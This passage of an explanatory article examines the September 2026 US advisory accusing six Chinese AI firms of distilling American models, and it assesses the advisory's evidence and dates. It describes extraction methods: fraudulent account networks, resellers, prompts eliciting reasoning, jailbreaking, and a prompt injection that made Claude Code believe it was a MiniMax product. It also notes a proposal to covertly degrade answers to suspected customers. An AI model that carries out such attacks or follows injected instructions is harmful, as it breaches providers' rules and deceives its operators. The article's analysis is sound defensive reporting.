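# Reactions to and Consequences of the September 2026 US Advisory on Chinese AI Distillation

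## Distillation, the earlier accusations and the September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 three US government agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their artificial intelligence (AI) models on the outputs of American ones "at an industrial scale". The accusation came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and businesses defend their networks, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, all of which develop large language models, the kind of AI that answers written requests. The agencies set out their case in a joint cybersecurity advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

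Over the next three months, Beijing replied, the two governments held talks, Washington issued a removal order against DeepSeek and imposed sanctions over trade secrets, and members of Congress pressed for further measures. US companies had been making the advisory's complaint in public since February, and some of the measures rest on other grounds, so not all of this can be attributed to the advisory.

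### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Engineers often call the stronger model the teacher and the one being trained the student.

A developer who wants a student that is good at analysing data, for example, first writes a large number of data-analysis tasks, or has a program write them. The developer sends these prompts to the teacher through its API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and receives its answers. The developer stores each answer with its prompt, discards the poor ones, and uses the rest as worked examples for fine-tuning the student, which means continuing the training of an existing model on a chosen body of text. During fine-tuning, a program adjusts the student's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the student is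 most likely to give answers like the teacher's. The developer never accesses the teacher's own parameters. In one case that Osmonbekov (2026) described for Fortune, the alleged distillation relied on fake accounts and innocuous-looking conversations and did not require stealing servers or smuggling chips.

A student model learns more from answers that include the reasoning. Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and a student trained on it can learn the method as well as the result. Distillers therefore go to some trouble to get it. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one technique. Accounts that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write that out step by step.

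In another variant, the teacher scores the student's attempts at a task against a rubric, and the training program shifts the student towards the kinds of attempts that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude in this way too. Seetharaman and Arámburo, writing for Reuters, defined distillation as this scoring alone, which is one reason press accounts of the technique do not always match.

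Distillation can be legitimate. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Google Cloud offers its customers tools for doing so. A developer may also distil an open-weight model, one whose owner has published the trained parameters for anyone to run, if the licence allows it. But the terms of use that customers accept when they open an account with a US AI company usually forbid them to train rival models on the outputs, and Google treats distillation of its Gemini models without permission as a breach. Some companies also restrict access by location. Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a developer in Beijing who gets access through a reseller breaks the rules whatever they use Claude for.

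Such resellers, known as "transfer stations", pass requests to US models for users whom the US companies do not serve. Anthropic found that they used networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

A single request reveals little about whether the sender is distilling a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Any office worker might send it, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Whether use is forbidden therefore depends on traffic patterns and who the customer really is. Hardly anyone except the provider can see either, and most of the accusations of 2026 rest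 on data that only the accuser holds.

### From company complaints to the White House

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the House select committee on China, accusing the Chinese start-up DeepSeek of trying "to free-ride" on the work of US laboratories through "new, obfuscated methods", according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been developing ways to get around its access restrictions through third-party routers. The company had been raising the matter privately since shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025.

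Google published its own findings the same month. TechInformed reported that the company had stopped, among other things, a cluster of more than 100,000 prompts meant to coerce Gemini into revealing its reasoning. Google attributed the attempts to researchers and private companies "globally", and in a separate post Google (2026) wrote of firms "all over the world". It did not present the attempts as a Chinese campaign. But in written testimony for a House hearing in April, Mahmood, a policy analyst, listed Google among the US companies that had accused Chinese ones, which is more than Google's wording supports.

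Anthropic's report of 23 February was the most specific of the three. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of these companies and the one OpenAI had singled out, accounted for about one per cent of the exchanges. The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, a number one busy programmer could reach, which helps explain why Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts.

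Anthropic said that it had identified each company "with high confidence" from internet addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners. In the Moonshot case, metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. These details are significant if accurate, but Anthropic published only the totals and an outline of its methods, not the records that would let an outsider check them. Anthropic had also long supported US export controls on chips, and it argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for them because distillation at this scale needs advanced chips.

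The White House took up the complaint on April 23, when Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal departments and agencies a memorandum on "adversarial distillation" (NSTM-4), as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill on the same subject the day before. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, principally in China, were running deliberate campaigns against US models. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to escape detection, and used "jailbreaking", which means wording prompts to get around a model's restrictions, to expose proprietary information.

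Kratsios named no company in the memo (Defense One, 2026). He promised to share information about the campaigns with US AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices for defence with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors to account. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thought these steps reasonable but too weak to stop Chinese laboratories, and regretted that Kratsios had left out the strongest tool, restrictions on chip exports. Uren suspected a diplomatic reason, since President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping a little over two weeks later.

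The State Department also told its posts abroad to raise distillation with their host governments and sent a formal protest to Beijing. China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

Anthropic's next accusation concerned Alibaba, a much larger company. In a letter of 10 June to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic called it the largest known distillation attack on the company to date. It exceeded the February total for three companies combined. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Anthropic dated the campaign from 22 April to 5 June, so it began the day before Kratsios signed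 his memo and continued for six weeks after it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, a public warning from the White House did not deter the operators. Anthropic wanted the government to do more, but export controls at the time did not cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov noted.

### The quarrel over Kimi K3

On 17 July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the company described as approaching the performance of Claude Fable, then Anthropic's most powerful model. On 22 July Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. Chiacu reported the accusation for Reuters the same day, though CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* later dated it to June. Kratsios also made a separate accusation about export controls, writing that Moonshot had acquired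 servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used them in Thailand.

Other officials went further within a day. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called Moonshot's alleged conduct a "heist" of American intellectual property. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that cannot receive controlled goods without an export licence. He made the threat hours after Kratsios's post, according to a commentary in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily (科技日报, *正听*, 2026).

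Before Kratsios's post, Moonshot had already denied rumours, circulating since K3's release, that it was a distilled model. Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's business with corporate customers, told reporters on 21 July that the rumours were false. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports Huang's explanation that K3 performed better because of original work on its architecture. After the post, the company gave Reuters no immediate comment, but an employee, Randy Xian, replied on X on 23 July. Xian wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on the 15th, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in fifteen days, which Xian called "Guinness World Record stuff" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

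The joke is weaker than it looks. Reuters reported that the US government had abruptly withdrawn Fable over security concerns about a month before K3 appeared, so at least some people had access to it before 1 July. A developer can also distill a model without training one from scratch, by fine-tuning a nearly finished model on the teacher's answers in the last weeks of work. Even so, the time available was short, and AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot could have distilled Fable in it. In *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, Chow (2026) noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3.

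That week, several AI specialists also objected on X that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so distillation might break a contract without being intellectual property theft. Another objection was that K3 was too good to be explained by distillation. Science and Technology Daily argued that copying homework does not produce top marks, and Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked Moonshot for releasing the model openly, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. The State Department had itself told diplomats in an April cable that distilled models seem to match the originals on selected tests but "do not replicate the full performance". If that is right, strong all-round results are evidence against K3 being mostly a copy, but they do not rule out that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers.

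Beijing replied through its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) on 27 July, six weeks before the advisory. A spokesperson said that the threats of sanctions had no basis in fact or law and amounted to "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson pointed to the close release dates of the two countries' models and said that many US companies had also distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson added that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their own government not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models, and that China would take "all necessary measures" if US action materially harmed its interests.

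### What the three agencies claimed

In the advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that the six companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from US frontier models since at least late 2024. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, typically a short word or part of a longer one. The models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. These figures are less precise than those the US companies had already published. Anthropic's two accusations alone add up to almost 45 million exchanges, and Anthropic also gave dates and the number of accounts for the later campaign.

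The agencies described the developers' methods in more detail. They wrote that Chinese developers spread their requests over the US companies' own APIs, cloud providers, transfer stations and aggregators. These last two are services that offer many companies' models through one connection and remove details about the user. If a provider blocks one route, software automatically switches the traffic to another. The developers also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams, which costs less than paying for each request. They check the quality of the answers they receive to detect when a provider has started giving them worse ones.

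Two of the advisory's claims are judgments that go beyond counting requests. The first is that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies did not assert that Beijing ordered or paid for the campaigns, and "likely" indicates that they were not certain it even knew about them. The second is that distillation forms the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement" to it. The agencies inferred this from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale is evidence of how much the companies wanted the data, not of how much it contributes to a finished model's ability, which was the central question in the July dispute over K3.

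The advisory was new mainly in the authority behind its accusations and the number of companies it named. Kratsios had named nobody in April and one company in July. Anthropic had already accused four of the six companies in the advisory, which added StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies also specified which US models each company had distilled and for what purpose. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) judged the advisory the government's most detailed public account so far.

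### Three recommendations and no orders

The agencies addressed their advice to US AI companies and asked for three immediate actions:

1. Detect distillation and limit it. Companies should watch for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, and in particular for subscriptions with usage out of proportion to their price, new accounts that run at the maximum from the start, and traffic on the scale of a large business.
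2. Change the answers that suspected distillers receive. The changes should be subtle, so that the data loses value as training material.
3. Share intelligence. Model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators should compare what they see, because a campaign that looks small to each of them may be large in total.

The advice on altered answers is the most delicate. A distiller who is openly refused moves to another account, but one who gets slightly worse answers may keep paying for them and train a worse student model. A legitimate customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would also get worse answers, and might not find out. Anthropic had recognized this difficulty in February, when it said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers".

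Anthropic had already announced work in all three areas by then. It was running detection systems and sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and in April Kratsios had promised that the government would help with sharing. A US company that tightens its defences after 8 September may therefore be following the advisory or continuing with a plan made several months earlier.

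No company has to follow the advice, because a cybersecurity advisory is legally just a notice. The agencies issued this one "to raise awareness", according to the announcement reproduced in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, and in the text they "alert" and "recommend". They set no deadline and no penalty for inaction, which is normal for an advisory. When CISA (2025) and its partners warned in August 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had compromised the routers of telecommunications companies, a more direct threat to national security, they too could only "strongly urge" network operators to hunt for the intruders. Such advisories circulate widely. Few water utilities have a frontier model to protect, but WaterISAC (2026), an information-sharing body for the sector, passed the distillation advisory on to its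 readers two days after it came out.

The advisory accused the six Chinese companies but did not penalize them. It froze no assets and blocked no sales, and no court had ruled on its contents. To penalize them, the US government has to use a separate power with its own legal test. The Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List. A 2018 law lets officials issue an exclusion and removal order, which bars federal agencies from buying or keeping a supplier's products. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of January 2023 requires sanctions for significant theft of trade secrets. AI companies can also close accounts or go to court over their terms of use. The advisory triggers none of these measures, but anyone who wants to use them can cite it as a public statement by three agencies.

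### Telling consequence from sequence

Whether a US move against a Chinese AI company after 8 September resulted from the advisory depends on the grounds given for it. A citation of the advisory is the best evidence of influence, though officials also cite documents to support decisions they had already made. If the people behind the move complain of Chinese distillation of US models but don't cite the advisory, the February company reports, the April memo or the dispute over K3 could explain it just as well. If the move rests on another ground, such as data security or chip smuggling, its timing alone is no reason to connect it to the advisory. Nothing that happened before 8 September can be a consequence, including Washington's decision in June not to blacklist DeepSeek and Bessent's threat of sanctions in July.

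## How well the advisory's evidence holds up

The three agencies published their conclusions but withheld most of their evidence. Outsiders can check the advisory against public release dates, licences and DeepSeek's technical papers, but not against the records of traffic to US models. On the public evidence, the general charge of large-scale unauthorized distillation is credible, but several claims about which US model helped to train which Chinese one cannot be right as written.

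### What the agencies alleged of each company

The NSA, CISA and FBI gave DeepSeek and Moonshot a passage each and covered the other four companies more briefly. In the table below, "agentic" tasks are those in which a model acts over several steps, for example by running programs.

| Company | Alleged period | US models | Capabilities sought | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, GPT-4o, "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" and GPT-5; Grok 4 | Legal work, writing, question answering, coaching, agentic functions | R1 and V3 |
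| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Eighteen entries, among them Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-20b | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, software engineering, mathematics | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue, image and character creation | Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Chain of thought, reinforcement learning, software engineering | M2 |
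| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5; five versions of GPT-5, up to GPT-5.2 | Coding and agentic functions | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning | – |

Neither SecureWorld nor CyberInsider named a Z.AI model that had benefited from distillation in its summary of the advisory. An obvious candidate is GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released on 16 June 2026, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models.

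Some of the alleged conduct is not distillation. The agencies wrote that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. That would break Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers whether or not MiniMax trained anything on the results. They also accused MiniMax of using prompt injection, slipping instructions into the text a model reads, to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

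### What the agencies showed and what they withheld

The advisory's passages on the companies consist of model names, rough dates and lists of skills. The quantities are vague ("millions of exchanges", "billions of tokens"), and the agencies did not count the exchanges for each company, although Anthropic had published such counts in February. The only footnote in the long passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot cites DeepSeek's own technical report.

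The agencies gave more detail on methods, matching the companies' behaviour to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. They also described four practices missing from the catalogue, which SecureWorld listed: getting around regional and subscription limits, routing all requests through central software, automatically removing identifying metadata, and choosing routes by cost. StepFun, for example, allegedly pooled its employees' accounts and spread sessions evenly among them.

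Part of the advisory's evidence matches what US companies had already published. Anthropic's February report described both MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and DeepSeek's requests for the reasoning behind finished answers. (Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, later attributed the switch to Moonshot instead.) If the agencies took such details from Anthropic without examining the underlying records, their agreement with the company does not independently confirm them.

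Other details are hard to explain from a US provider's logs. A provider sees the requests that reach it, but not how the distiller's software picks the cheapest route or how the distiller tests whether the answers have got worse. If the agencies know about these things, they probably got their information from inside the Chinese companies or from the resellers in between. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, which would explain both how the agencies know and why they don't say how. But this is a guess, and the secrecy could also be hiding weak evidence.

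The advisory's least supported claim is that the Chinese government knew about the distillation. SecureWorld observed that the agencies only inferred this. CyberScoop went further than the agencies, describing the practice as "tacitly encouraged" by China's leaders.

### Checking the dates

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At least nine of the twelve US models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train V3 and R1 came out after R1. The table lists each US model's public release and the first DeepSeek model to come out after it.

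| US model | Public release | Next DeepSeek release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024* |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024* |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
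| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

*Counting only the R1 and V3 lines, and not DeepSeek's earlier models.

The two remaining entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names OpenAI used. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

So the claim fails in two ways. First, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a mini model existed in time to help train the original V3 and R1. Second, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the alleged campaign had ended. DeepSeek could not have queried those three models then without access to unreleased versions, which the agencies did not allege. Grok 4 is a borderline case because "mid-2025" is imprecise.

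"R1" and "V3" could be read more generously as families of models. DeepSeek kept the names for later versions, and NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-v3.1-terminus* calls a September 2025 version an "updated checkpoint of the DeepSeek-V3 family". On that reading, GPT-5 could have contributed to later versions of V3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to explain, because Anthropic released it on the same day that DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, as DeepSeek's news page (DeepSeek (2026)) shows. The first model it could have helped was therefore V3.2 in December. Even on this reading, the list of models is plausible only if the campaign ran until the autumn of 2025, several months longer than the agencies stated.

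R1-0528, the revised R1 of May 2025, fits the allegation best. Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews were available while DeepSeek was preparing it, and it was much better than the first R1. According to DeepSeek's change log, the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 70.0 to 87.5 per cent. There is also some evidence from outside the US government and US AI companies. In June 2025 the developer Sam Paech reported that R1-0528 tended to use words and phrases typical of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shared vocabulary is weak proof of distillation, since models also learn one another's phrases from the web.

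The dates for the other companies are mostly consistent. The US models on Alibaba's and StepFun's lists were all available in the periods given. Moonshot could have used GPT-4o for Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025. The allegation that it used Fable for K3 depends on the short interval that researchers were already arguing about in July. MiniMax's list has an error like those in DeepSeek's. MiniMax released M2 on 27 October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, so MiniMax could have used Gemini only for a later version of M2.

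The agencies mention only late 2025 in their passage on Alibaba, although Anthropic had accused the company of its largest known campaign, which ran from April to June 2026.

CyberInsider and SecureWorld both repeated the claim that DeepSeek had used GPT-5, and Paganini repeated the period of late 2024 to mid-2025. None of them noted that the claim conflicts with those dates.

### An open model on the list

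Moonshot's eighteen entries include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run, modify and sell the model and does not forbid training other models on its outputs. A company can download the model and run it on its own computers without an OpenAI account or a transfer station. Moonshot would not have broken OpenAI's rules by distilling it, yet the agencies listed it as part of a campaign they call malicious.

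The same list also includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", Google's nickname for that model. It counts Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice, with and without its "thinking" mode. It also includes GPT-3, although OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models from its API in January 2024, well before the alleged campaign began. CyberScoop's figure of 18 "different" US models is therefore too high.

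The agencies may have copied the names from a reseller's menu or from the settings of Moonshot's routing software. Such lists often include duplicates, retired models and free ones. If so, the advisory's list would be good evidence that Moonshot had built a way to reach many US models, but much weaker evidence that it had trained on each of them. Copying might also explain the impossible dates in DeepSeek's list, though careless drafting would too.

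### Whether distillation is the "core"

The agencies' boldest technical claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, cannot be true by volume. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's main training data as 14.8 trillion tokens. One billion tokens is about 0.007 per cent of that. Even if each of the almost 45 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to four Chinese companies had yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 90 billion, or 0.6 per cent of the data for this one model. V3.1 was trained further on long documents, using 630 billion and 209 billion tokens, according to a copy of DeepSeek's description published by Jiekou AI, a reseller. One billion is about 0.1 per cent of the combined total.

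But volume is a poor measure of importance, because distilled answers are most useful in post-training, which uses far fewer examples than pre-training. In pre-training, the longest stage, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text and picks up vocabulary, facts and common patterns of argument. It is then knowledgeable but unreliable at following instructions or working through a problem. In post-training, developers use carefully chosen examples to teach the model to apply what it has learned.

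DeepSeek's own papers show the difference in scale. For the post-training of V3 it used 1.5 million examples, and for R1 about 800,000. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. That is next to nothing beside 14.8 trillion tokens, but it is almost a fifth of the number of examples in R1's set. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would fill such a set sixteen times over. (These comparisons only indicate scale. Anthropic did not say that its exchanges had gone into R1, and many of them may have been useless for training.)

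DeepSeek also tested distillation directly in the R1 paper, and it worked much better than reinforcement learning for a model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen model of that size by large-scale reinforcement learning, with a program rewarding correct answers. It fine-tuned another copy on the 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by R1. The first copy solved 47.0 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, and the second solved 72.6 per cent.

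Far smaller datasets can also work. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions paired with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The fine-tuned model outperformed an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. A few million tokens were enough because Alibaba had already trained Qwen on trillions. The 1,000 examples taught the model to reason at greater length with knowledge it already had, and they could not have given a weak model that knowledge.

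There is also good evidence that a Chinese laboratory can build a model that reasons well without a US teacher model. To make R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the pre-trained V3, with no worked examples. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Other laboratories have since made large gains with similar methods.

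The agencies' list for DeepSeek does not match this history well. R1 became famous for mathematics, programming and long chains of thought. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the only two models on the list that were certainly available before R1, do not produce that kind of reasoning. OpenAI had sold a reasoning model, o1, since September 2024, but the agencies did not list it. Most of the skills they listed, such as legal work, creative writing and answering questions, matter to a commercial product but have little to do with what made R1 remarkable.

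Specialists who wrote before the advisory generally thought that distillation was valuable but that its exact contribution was unknown. Toner (2026), in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, explained that how advanced a model becomes depends heavily on the amount of high-quality data, so researchers look for ways to generate it automatically. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, called such synthetic data arguably the most useful method researchers have for improving models from day to day. Lambert also noted that in textbook distillation, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. API customers do not get these probabilities and mostly see the text the teacher chose, which gives the student less information.

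Showing that distillation was the core would require training the same model with and without the US data and comparing the results. The companies could do this, but the agencies probably could not. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* noted in October that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures quantify distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole.

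Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicted that losing the US data would be only a temporary setback for the companies that had come to rely on it. Independent laboratories would suffer most, and large technology companies would suffer less because they have plenty of their own data. If this is right, "core" may describe Moonshot or MiniMax better than it describes Alibaba, and the agencies were wrong to apply one word to all six.

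### The $5.6 million figure

The agencies also called DeepSeek's "publicly quoted training costs of $5.6M" misleading, because they leave out "the true cost of the data" acquired through distillation. In the V3 report, DeepSeek had shown how it reached the figure. It counted the hours for which its graphics processors (GPUs) had worked on the final training run and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

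| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek wrote in the same passage that the total covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. The agencies are right that $5.6 million is not the full cost of creating V3, but DeepSeek had said so itself. Investors and journalists misread the figure by treating the cost of one training run as the cost of a frontier model. Stan (2026) recalled in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that the figure had convinced markets that such a model cost no more than a house in London.

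SecureWorld noted that the agencies offered no cost accounting. By a rough estimate, buying distilled data would not have changed the total much. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of GPT-4o's output. At that price, ten billion tokens cost $100,000, less than 2 per cent of DeepSeek's figure. Prompts would add to the cost, but resellers often charge less than the official price.

The agencies may instead have used "true cost" to mean what US companies had spent developing the models whose answers DeepSeek took, which would be a far larger sum. No company counts a rival's research budget among its own training costs, but that spending matters when V3 is cited as proof that frontier AI had become cheap. If V3 depended on a more expensive model, someone still had to pay for that model. The agencies gave no figures to show whether it did, and most of the models they listed did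 not exist when DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million.

### What DeepSeek has published about its data

DeepSeek has described its training data in more detail than many US companies, though not in enough detail to settle the matter. It wrote in the V3 report that it had generated the reasoning examples for post-training with an internal model of the R1 series. For other tasks, such as creative writing and simple questions, it reported that an older DeepSeek model had drafted the answers and human annotators had checked them. By this account, DeepSeek used distillation with its own models as the teachers.

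It described R1's training similarly. DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand long examples of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning, and then had the improved model write most of the 800,000 examples for the next round of training. DeepSeek published R1's parameters but not these examples, so outsiders can't search them for traces of GPT or Claude.

*Nature* published a revised, peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to pre-train V3 contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. This could explain why V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT when it was first released, but so could deliberate distillation.

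One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he could not completely rule out that R1 had been trained on OpenAI's outputs. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method showed that DeepSeek had probably not needed those outputs. His judgment and DeepSeek's denial both concern the original R1. Most of the advisory's list concerns later models, about which DeepSeek has published less. Even if the denial was true in January 2025, it would not rule out distillation of Gemini that spring.

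The agencies' passage on DeepSeek also covers events only up to mid-2025 and does not mention V4, which the company released in preview in April 2026. The evidence of a continuing strategy at DeepSeek, the best known of the six companies, therefore comes from an earlier generation of models.

### How outside experts judged the accusations

ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that Beijing dismissed the advisory within a day. Hardly any independent experts denied that Chinese companies distil US models, but they disagreed about how much distillation helps and what to call it.

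Those who wanted a firmer US response could cite several kinds of evidence. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, found "clear evidence" of distillation attempts and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had each identified DeepSeek. The case is stronger because the two companies have separate records, although both compete with DeepSeek.

Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* uses Chinese sources, which makes it a useful check on the American ones. It cites academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 on how to distil the reasoning of leading models, and some on how to avoid detection. Researchers connected with China's armed forces, its defence industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote much of the work on avoiding detection. The papers show that the methods in the advisory are real and that people in China work on them,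 but they are not evidence about what DeepSeek or StepFun did.

A more indirect argument is based on computing power. Just Security cited a Federal Reserve analysis that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. It also cited a suggestion from the Brookings Institution that distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come so close to the frontier with so much less computing power. More efficient designs and smuggled chips would also narrow the gap. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 suggests that a gap remains, because the model's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was already six months old, and not to those of GPT-5.5, which Z.AI had allegedly distilled by then.

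Lambert is harder to place on either side. In *The distillation panic*, published in Interconnects in May 2026, he accepted that some Chinese laboratories were hacking or jailbreaking APIs and thought it important to stop them. But he called "distillation attacks" a "horrible term", because it would make a technique that universities and businesses need look suspiciously like theft. LawAI noted that Kratsios had made the same distinction when he described legitimate distillation as a "vital part" of creating open models. The agencies also made it when they called distillation "legitimate and useful", and then listed an open model that Moonshot was free to distil.

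Security analysts paid more attention to whether the advisory would help a provider catch distillers. Paganini thought that any single warning sign, such as an account in use around the clock, might mean nothing, and that the agencies were relying on the combination. He warned that a company whose many developers share accounts could show the same signs. The agencies have a similar problem with their own attributions, because transfer stations hide who is behind a request.

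## How the Chinese government and the six companies answered

The Chinese government responded to the advisory twice on 9 September, through the foreign ministry in the afternoon and the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, in the evening. The six companies appear to have let the government respond for them. MOFCOM's best argument was that US companies also distil Chinese models. This is true, but in the known cases the US companies used open-weight models whose licences allowed distillation, while the three US agencies objected mainly to concealed access to closed models.

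### Two ministries, two defences

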